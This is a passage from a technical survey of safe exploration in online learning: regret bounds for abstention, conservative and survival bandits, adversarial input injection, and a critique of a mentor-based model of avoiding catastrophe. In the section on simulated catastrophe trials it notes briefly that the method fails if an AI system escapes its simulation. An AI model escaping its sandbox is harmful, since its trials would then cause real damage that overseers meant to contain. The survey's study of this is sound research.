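The size of the cubes is a compromise. If committing in some cube costs m on average, the learner needs about log T/m² commits to be sure that the cube is harmful, so it loses about log T/m there in total. With smaller cubes, it has to repeat this in more places. With larger cubes, rewards vary more within each one, and the learner may go on committing in cubes that are slightly harmful. Outside the ball it misses a reward of at most 1 per round. Adding up these losses, Liaw and Plaut obtain an expected regret of order

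(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (log T)^(n+1) + T × P,

where σ² measures the noise and P is the probability that an input lies at least log T from the origin. For any fixed distribution P goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear. In the impossible case above, the inputs move away as T grows, and P is 1.

Always abstaining has regret at most T, so the bound is useful only once it falls below T. The next table shows when its first term drops below T, with L + σ² and the hidden constant both set to 1.

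| Dimension n | Power of T | Rounds until the first term is below T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 3/4 | 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 6/7 | 10⁹⁹ |
| 10 | 11/12 | 10³⁹⁰ |

The second term depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, it goes to zero. For Cauchy inputs, P is about 4.6% with a million rounds and still 3.1% with a billion. A designer who knows how heavy the tails are can choose a larger ball, but mistakes inside it will then do more harm.

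The algorithm also needs L and the noise level as inputs. If L is set too low, committing inside the ball can cause a larger loss than the designer expected.

### Four simulated worlds

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a standard Cauchy distribution, and the payoff for committing was either 1 for every input x or 1 − |x|. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a version of UCB that divides the inputs into intervals but has no trusted region.

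The trusted-region algorithm did well in all four settings. UCB did well in three but failed badly when inputs followed a Cauchy distribution and the payoff from committing was 1 − |x|.

The difference comes from the tails. The most extreme of 500,000 normal inputs is typically about 11 from the center, so even a reckless trial loses only about 10. The most extreme of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically about 460,000 away, and committing there loses almost as much as 500,000 perfect rounds could earn. The trusted region had a radius of 13.1, which excluded about 4.8% of the Cauchy inputs. Always abstaining would also be safe, but its expected regret in this setting is about 140,000.

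These tests favored the algorithm because the rewards satisfied the theorem's assumptions exactly. Liaw and Plaut present them as illustrations and found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that would allow a fair comparison.

### Paying for trials out of a known baseline

If the default action earns something, the learner can risk part of those earnings on experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time. They require that after every round, the total of the chosen arms' mean rewards is at least 1 − α times what the default arm would have earned.

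Suppose the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1. The rule requires 0.45 per round, so each round with the default arm adds 0.05 to a surplus. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible arm has a mean of 0, and one trial of it uses up 0.45 of the surplus. Nine rounds with the default arm therefore build enough surplus for one trial of any other arm.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the arm that UCB would pull and cautiously estimates what the surplus would be after pulling it. It pulls that arm if the estimate is not negative, and the default arm otherwise. With k other arms and a default mean of μ₀, its regret is of order √(kT) + k/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors. For four other arms and a million rounds, these terms are 2,000 and 80, so the safety rule adds little regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

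Building up the whole surplus before exploring is simpler, but it multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) refines the safety check, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the rule to the rewards the learner collects instead of the arms' means.

Liaw and Plaut point out that this approach needs a limit on the loss from each trial and a default that exceeds the requirement by a known amount. If one trial could lose a million, the default arm in the example would need 20 million rounds to cover the loss. If the possible loss has no limit, no surplus is large enough. In their own model, the default's payoff is 0, so a surplus would never build up.

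### Rehearsing catastrophes

A designer can also let the learner make its mistakes where they do no harm. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. *Online Learning 2*, a 2016 Alignment Forum post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, treats avoiding catastrophes as a bandit problem. In an initial exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms and observe their reward and risk, because the trials are simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. It then picks one arm to use in the real world.

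Each arm is a policy that responds to varying inputs. Its payoff on an input is its reward minus C/τ, where C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is the risk tolerance, a very small number such as 10⁻²⁰. Standard bandit methods need a number of trials proportional to the square of the range of payoffs. That range is about 10²⁰ here, so these methods are useless.

The post therefore assumes that the learner knows how often each input will occur in the real world and has a guess, for each arm, about which inputs are dangerous. The guess can be poor, but it must contain a grain of truth, meaning that no input's true share of the arm's risk is more than *a* times its guessed share. For example, if a tenth of an arm's risk comes from icy roads at night and *a* = 100, the guess must assign at least 0.1% to such roads. At least one arm must also be free of catastrophic risk.

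The learner then draws inputs from its guess, so that it sees dangerous ones often, and corrects for seeing them more often than they occur in the real world. It also caps the penalty for risk at a × (b + ε), where b is the largest possible reward and ε is the shortfall it accepts. The cap doesn't make a dangerous arm look acceptable, because an arm with a penalty that high already does worse than the safe arm.

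The number of trials is now of order

k × (b + a(b + ε))² × log(1/δ) / ε²,

where k is the number of arms and δ is the accepted chance of failure. It does not depend on τ. For ten arms, b = 1, a = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 37 million trials, compared with 3 × 10⁴³ for the standard approach, ignoring constants.

The idea also extends to a learner that alternates between harmless trials and real use while an adversary chooses the rewards and risks. This learner needs estimates of how often to check each action. The estimates may be too high, but overall by at most a constant factor. Regret and the number of trials are both of order T^(5/6), which is 100,000 when T is a million rounds.

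*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every input may be very hard to find. It also warns that the method fails if an AI system can escape its simulation, because its trials would then do real harm.

### Budgets that can run out

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a learner that starts with a budget of B and adds each round's reward, which lies between −1 and 1. The learner is ruined, and play stops, the first time the budget falls to zero or below. Rewards are added here rather than multiplied, but ruin is still permanent, just as a product stays at zero once one factor is zero. The learner could be an investor, or a clinical trial that an ethics committee will end if the treatments do too much harm.

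If one arm never loses anything, the learner can rule out ruin by always pulling the arm with the best average so far, as long as B is larger than the number of other arms. The learner can then lose at most 1 in total on each of the other arms before the safe arm has a better average.

Without such an arm, every learner runs some risk of ruin, and the safest arm need not be the most profitable. Suppose rewards are −1, 0 or 1. A slow arm wins in 10% of rounds and loses in 1%, so its mean reward is 0.09. A fast arm wins in 60% and loses in 40%, so its mean reward is 0.2. If the learner pulls only one arm, its probability of eventual ruin is (chance of losing / chance of winning)^B, where B is its starting budget. With a budget of 5, that is 0.001% for the slow arm and 13% for the fast one. A good learner should rely on the slow arm until its budget is large and then switch to the fast one.

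Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy, there is a set of arms on which some other policy earns more by an amount proportional to T. They therefore look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one for which no other policy does at least as well on every set of arms and better on some.

Their solution first divides the budget among the arms. The learner may pull an arm only while that arm has money left from its own share and winnings. The learner is ruined only if every arm loses its share, so the probability of ruin is the product of the arms' separate probabilities of doing so. For example, suppose a budget of 10 is split equally between the fast arm and an arm that loses more often than it wins. If the learner kept pulling both, the bad arm would certainly lose its share and the fast arm would lose its share with probability 13%, so the probability of ruin is also 13%. A learner that knew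 which arm was good would give it the whole budget and reduce the risk to 1.7%. Riou and colleagues prove that any policy with a lower probability of ruin than such a product for some sets of arms must have a higher one for others.

A learner that follows this plan forever may abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls. The full algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, uses UCB to choose among the arms that still have money. When the total budget exceeds B² log T, it divides that amount among the arms again, and it repeats this at twice that level, three times that level and so on. With B = 10 and a million rounds, it first does this when the budget reaches about 1,380. By then, retrying an arm that did badly earlier adds very little risk.

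This algorithm is Pareto-optimal when rewards are −1, 0 or 1. As T grows, its probability of ruin approaches that of the simple divided budget, and if it survives, its average reward approaches the best arm's mean. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) includes the trade-off in the objective, with a parameter that sets the weight given to avoiding ruin.

The budget protects the learner only because the learner can lose at most 1 in each round. A learner with a budget of 10 therefore always has at least ten rounds to learn from. If losses were unbounded, play could end in the first round.

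### Abstaining when an adversary plants inputs

Abstention can also protect a learner from an adversary who plants misleading inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that answers yes-or-no questions. In each round, the input is either clean, meaning drawn from a fixed distribution, or chosen by the adversary, and the learner doesn't know which. It can answer or abstain. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but abstaining counts against the learner only on clean inputs.

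In the first section, an adversary forced a learner of thresholds to make endless mistakes. The learner can prevent this by abstaining. Suppose it knows that clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and there are a million rounds. Each new input inside the interval where the cutoff could still lie splits that interval into two parts, and the learner answers as if the cutoff were in the larger part. Every mistake then at least halves the interval. After 20 mistakes, the interval is less than a millionth wide, and from then on the learner abstains on any input inside it. The adversary can send any number of inputs there, but on average fewer than one clean input will fall there in the million rounds.

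Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the class has VC dimension d, a learner that knows the clean distribution makes at most about 3.5 × d log T mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 48 mistakes.

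The learner does much worse if it doesn't know the clean distribution. Against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance, it can keep mistakes over T rounds to order T^α and abstentions on clean inputs to order dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this for all classes. With d = 1, α = ½ and a million rounds, each number is about 1,000. With α = 0, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, which is still not safe enough if the first mistake could be fatal, and the learner may abstain on a fixed share of all clean inputs.

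### When no rule is always right

These results assume that some rule in the class gives the correct answer every time. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) removes this assumption. The adversary may choose the correct answers arbitrarily, and the theorem compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in the class.

Montasser's algorithm uses brackets. A bracket for a rule is a pair of rules, one that answers "yes" only where the original does and one that answers "yes" everywhere the original does. For a threshold at 0.3, the pair could be thresholds at 0.299 and 0.301. Each bracket defines an expert that answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ, so it never makes a mistake that the original rule would have avoided. The learner uses Hedge to choose among these experts.

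At the start of each block of rounds, the learner builds new brackets from all the inputs so far, including the planted ones. It uses only pairs of rules that agree on every one of these inputs. The two rules in each pair therefore agree on all the clean inputs, without the learner having to identify them, and are unlikely to disagree on the next clean one.

With α = ⅓, the learner's expected mistakes beyond those of the best rule and its expected abstentions on clean inputs are both of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. The result holds even if the adversary adapts to the learner's past behavior. It covers half-spaces and some neural networks, but not every class with a finite VC dimension, because some need far too many brackets.

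The main theorem assumes that the learner sees the correct answer in every round, even after abstaining. A computer processor that can either guess the outcome of a condition and start work early or wait until it knows will see the answer both ways, but a robot that declines a dangerous job never finds out how the job would have gone. Montasser proves nearly the same rates for a learner that sees the answer only when it doesn't abstain, and compares it with the rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the rounds where the learner doesn't abstain. This feedback is closer to Liaw and Plaut's, but each mistake still counts as 1, however much harm it does.

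## How framing changes what the results seem to cover

Plaut and colleagues list five differences between their mentor model and standard online learning. The learner maximizes a product instead of a sum, its total regret must go to zero (subconstant regret), it gets feedback only when it asks, it has a mentor, and it can rely on local generalization. The product is the most conspicuous difference, but dropping it would change the theorems far less than dropping the mentor, local generalization or the requirement of subconstant regret.

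### Replacing the product with a sum

If the learner had to maximize the sum of its payoffs instead of their product, with the rest of the model unchanged, it would behave in exactly the same way, because it never sees a payoff. The proved rates would also be the same, because the bounds on additive and multiplicative regret differ by a factor of 2 divided by the mentor's payoff floor, which does not depend on the number of rounds, T. The impossibility theorem also covers both kinds of regret. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques work equally well for sums and products, but say they emphasize the product because they want to avoid catastrophe.

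A bound on the sum of the learner's shortfalls also limits how far its product can fall below the mentor's, even without a floor. If we replace the mentor's payoffs with the learner's one round at a time, each replacement lowers the product by at most the learner's shortfall in that round, because all the other factors are at most 1. After T replacements, the product has fallen by at most the sum of the shortfalls. In the threshold example, the expected sum was at most 0.095, so the learner's chance of surviving a million rounds is at most 9.5 percentage points below the mentor's.

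This is consistent with the first section, where a learner with a single payoff of 0 and one that always received 0.999 both had an additive regret of 1. That regret looked excellent only as an average over 1,000 rounds. If the expected total regret against a perfect mentor must stay below 0.01, the probability of a mistake that is certain to be fatal can be at most 1%.

Relaxing the regret target weakens the guarantee far more than replacing the product does. With regret of √T, which is sublinear but not subconstant, a learner that maximizes the product keeps practically none of the mentor's chance of surviving a million rounds. So most of the protection that seems to come from the product comes from requiring subconstant regret, which the mentor and local generalization make achievable.

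That conclusion is inferred from the theorems, but the 2026 follow-up supports it. In it, Plaut and colleagues say they use logarithms for consistency with earlier literature. They base their theorem about rewards on additive regret, so they don't have to assume a floor.

The right target also depends on the units. *Online Learning 3*, a later post in the same series as *Online Learning 2*, aims only for sublinear regret in a problem with catastrophes. *Online Learning 2* divides each risk by a tolerance, such as 10⁻²⁰, before counting it against the learner. In those units, a regret of 100,000 that came entirely from risk would mean a total risk of 10⁻¹⁵.

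### Reasons to keep the product

When payoffs are chances of survival, people care about their product, and the product shows how small regret has to be. In the example behind the impossibility theorem, a shortfall of 4 left the learner with a 2% chance of surviving, though 4 looks small in a sum of a million payoffs.

The product framing also draws attention to zeros, because a single zero makes multiplicative regret infinite. Anyone who proves a bound on that regret must explain why a zero cannot happen or does no harm. An investor can hold several assets, Ghosh's bandit learner needs a floor, and the learner with a mentor uses a distance test to keep its payoffs close to the mentor's.

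The two measures differ most when the mentor does badly. Suppose the mentor's payoff in some round is 0.02 and the learner's is 0.01. This adds 0.01 to the additive regret but makes the learner's product half what it would have been with the mentor's payoff. An investor would end up with half as much money, while a patient's chance of survival would fall by at most one percentage point. Additive regret is arguably the better guide for survival in this case.

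For an investor who can divide a stake, the product is essential, because the mixture identity depends on money that grows by multiplication.

### One paper in three versions

Plaut and colleagues changed both their theorems and how they described them between May 2024 and the paper's publication at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. They began with a contextual bandit, a bandit problem where the learner sees an input before each choice. The table compares the main positive result in each version.

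| | May 2024 | January 2025 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Contextual bandit | Online learning | Online learning |
| Similar inputs | Lipschitz payoffs | Local generalization | Local generalization |
| Mentor | Optimal | Any | Any with a payoff floor |
| Inputs | Random, from one distribution | Smooth or adversarial | Smooth or adversarial |
| Policy class | Finite Natarajan dimension | Finite VC or Littlestone dimension | Finite VC or Littlestone dimension |

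Several of these changes made the theorem wider. Smooth inputs include independent draws from a fixed smooth distribution, and a mentor no longer has to be optimal. Local generalization is also weaker than the assumption it replaced. If the mentor is optimal, Lipschitz payoffs imply local generalization, but the reverse is false. Suppose every action becomes 10% riskier as soon as the road freezes. The payoffs jump, so they are not Lipschitz, yet copying the mentor's action from just above freezing loses nothing. (In the January version, Plaut and colleagues stated this implication the wrong way round. They corrected it before publication.)

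The new dimensions mattered less. Natarajan dimension extends VC dimension to more than two actions. When there are finitely many actions, a class with finite Natarajan dimension also has finite VC dimension for each question of the form "would the mentor take this action?"

Replacing "contextual bandit" with "online learning" mainly changes how the result is described. The new description links the result to a well-known theory of which classes are learnable, which makes it easy to claim that catastrophic risk makes no difference to learnability.

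The last revision replaced the difference between products with the difference between their logarithms. This stricter measure strengthens the guarantee but weakens the impossibility result, because expected logarithmic regret is infinite even if only one run in a million ends with a product of zero. Infinite regret alone would not show that this usually happens, so in the published paper, Plaut and colleagues prove separately that the learner's worst-case chance of avoiding it goes to zero. They also extend the impossibility result to additive regret, for which the January version already had a subconstant upper bound.

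Some revisions made the description narrower and more accurate. According to the January abstract, any algorithm either "constantly queries" the mentor or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The published abstract replaces "constantly queries" with "queries the mentor at a linear rate", which can mean asking in only 1% of rounds. It also mentions the assumption that the learner can transfer knowledge between similar inputs, which the January abstract omitted.

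ICML's 2025 rules make the reviews of accepted papers public. Plaut and colleagues thank their reviewers for helpful feedback, but the versions of their paper do not show which changes, if any, the reviewers prompted.

### Is everything learnable still learnable with risk?

Plaut and colleagues summarize their result too broadly in the abstract. They write that if a policy class is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with such risk, provided the learner can ask for help. Their own example of a mentor with one hidden interval shows that this is false if taken literally. That class is easy to learn when mistakes are recoverable, but not when any mistake is fatal and local generalization fails. They state the result more carefully in the introduction, with both the mentor and local generalization as conditions.

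The word "learnable" can also make the mentor theorem seem broader than it is. Standard theory can compare a learner with the best rule in a class even when no rule is always right, but the mentor theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class. If the best policy in the class instead disagrees with the mentor in 1% of a million rounds, the bound on mistakes in the threshold example rises from about 950 to 10,950, and the guaranteed chance of survival falls from 91% to about 33%.

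The 2026 follow-up proves a formal version of the slogan for any suitable standard algorithm and limits how many mistakes that algorithm may make. If an input consists of n measurements, the distance limit cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/n), or the learner might have to ask in every round. Each mistake can increase the loss by as much as L times this limit, so the total loss goes to zero only if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than T^(1/n). For ten measurements and a million rounds, T^(1/n) is about 4. Sublinear regret in the standard model does not guarantee such slow growth. A class with finite Littlestone dimension does guarantee it if the class contains the mentor's policy, because the number of mistakes with full feedback is then bounded.

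In other cases the slogan understates what a learner can do. A learner that knows a class containing the mentor's policy could ask the mentor only when the policies that fit all the answers so far disagree about the current input. The mentor's policy is always one of these, so when they agree, the learner can act without risking a mistake. It doesn't need local generalization or distances. With a list of N policies, each question rules out at least one, so the learner asks at most N − 1 times. With thresholds and uniformly random inputs, it asks at most about 29 times on average in a million rounds, while the bound for the general algorithm is 121,000 queries.

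This method also has limits. If the mentor takes action 1 only in a very narrow interval, the learner asks in nearly every round, since the interval could always lie between the inputs it has seen. An adversary can also keep choosing inputs near a threshold. Such methods belong to active learning, the study of learners that choose what to ask. Plaut and colleagues think ideas from this field could be useful, but they know of no results there that account for irreversible harm.

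Summaries for general readers describe the results most broadly. In the lay summary on the conference website, Plaut and colleagues write that under "some mild conditions" their algorithm is "guaranteed to avoid catastrophe". The theorem guarantees only that the learner's chance of survival is close to the mentor's when T is large enough. The conditions are demanding, since the learner must know the policy class and measure distances reliably. In a research agenda for AI safety, Plaut separates the question of how to detect unfamiliar situations from the question of how to behave in them. The mentor theorems address the second question and assume the first is already solved.

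The word "unbounded" also needs qualifying. The algorithm can handle inputs with no fixed limit on their size, but the bound on queries grows as the inputs spread out. If the inputs in the threshold example lay between 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, the bound would exceed the million rounds available.

### What happens without each assumption

In the table, "proved" marks theorems by Plaut and colleagues, "argued" marks points they make without a theorem, and "inferred" marks consequences of their theorems or proofs.

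| Assumption dropped | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A mentor | The learner cannot tell a fatal action from a safe one before trying it | Argued |
| A limit on the policy class | With rare queries, the worst-case chance of survival goes to zero | Proved |
| Local generalization | Rare queries can lead to almost certain ruin even with a VC dimension of 2 and uniform inputs | Proved |
| Smooth inputs, for classes with only a finite VC dimension | Some classes remain learnable, such as thresholds in one dimension, but the general case is open | Proved for some classes |
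| Mentor's policy in the known class | The regret bound grows with the number of disagreements | Inferred |
| Reliable distances | The learner may copy an answer that is fatal for the new input | Inferred |
| A payoff floor | Multiplicative regret may be undefined, but the additive bound still holds | Proved |
| A known number of rounds | Phases of doubling length keep queries rare, but total regret no longer goes to zero | Inferred |
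| A shared sequence of inputs | Regret in total reward is still sublinear if the chances of moving between states also satisfy local generalization | Proved |

### Three names for the same formula

The sum of the logarithms of the payoffs has at least three interpretations, each with its own assumptions. Investors call it log wealth. Economists use it, or the geometric mean derived from it, to measure Nash welfare. In the mentor model, it is the logarithm of the chance of survival.

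| | Log wealth | Nash welfare | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payoff | Growth of money in a round | Expected benefit to one person | Chance of avoiding catastrophe in a round |
| A payoff of zero | Total loss, which an investor can avoid by holding several assets | One person can expect nothing | Certain catastrophe |
| Feedback | Everyone can see all the prices | Only the chosen treatment's result | The mentor's answers |
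| Benchmark | Best portfolio in hindsight | Arm with the highest mean | Mentor, good or bad |

Suppose a learner receives 0.99 times the benchmark's payoff in each of 1,000 rounds. Its multiplicative regret is about 10 whether the payoffs represent investment returns, treatment benefits or chances of survival. If the benchmark is an investment that grows by 5% a round, the learner ends with only 0.004% of the benchmark's wealth but has multiplied its money by about 7 × 10¹⁶. If the benchmark is a treatment with a mean benefit of 1, the learner's geometric mean benefit is 0.99, which looks excellent. If the benchmark is a perfectly safe mentor, the learner has a 0.004% chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds.

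The names can also make a guarantee seem to carry over from one setting to another. A learner that cannot divide its stake can match the investor's guarantee, a tenth of the best expert's product, in expectation by choosing one of ten experts at random and following it throughout. This strategy needs no feedback, but it isn't safe. If one expert is perfectly safe and the others are fatal, the learner survives with a probability of 10%.

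The word "welfare" suggests a different person in each round, so a reader who thinks of one person's survival may overlook that Nash regret averages payoffs before multiplying them. Plaut and colleagues observe that, in their terms, a vanishing Nash regret means the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, while their own result concerns the total. This comparison is helpful, but it holds only if the best arm has a mean of 1. Otherwise, the average approaches the best arm's chance of catastrophe.

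The paper also contrasts its subconstant regret with the "sublinear" regret of earlier work on products. The label is accurate, but it covers both a regret of √T and the investor's far smaller constant regret of log N.

### Survival without lasting effects

The model does not represent a decision's lasting effects, because it scores the mentor on the inputs the learner encounters. The word "survival" wrongly suggests that the model follows a decision's consequences over time.

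For example, suppose a self-driving car can take a dry road or an icy mountain pass. Turning onto either is safe, but even the mentor has only a 50% chance of crossing the pass without a crash. The dry road is perfectly safe, so the mentor would take it. If the learner takes the pass and then drives exactly as the mentor would, its regret is zero, because the mentor's payoff on the pass is also 0.5 in the model. If each made the whole trip separately, the mentor would always survive and the learner would survive half the time.

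A designer could try to fix this by including the danger of the pass in the payoff for the turn. But that danger depends on how the car drives afterwards, so the payoff would no longer depend only on the current input and action. The designer would also have to avoid counting that danger again in the payoff for the pass.

In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues explain that catastrophe is impossible in standard online learning because rewards are bounded and the learner and the benchmark face the same states. Their survival model also meets both conditions, and it has no states that a learner cannot leave, so catastrophe is possible there only because of what the payoffs represent.
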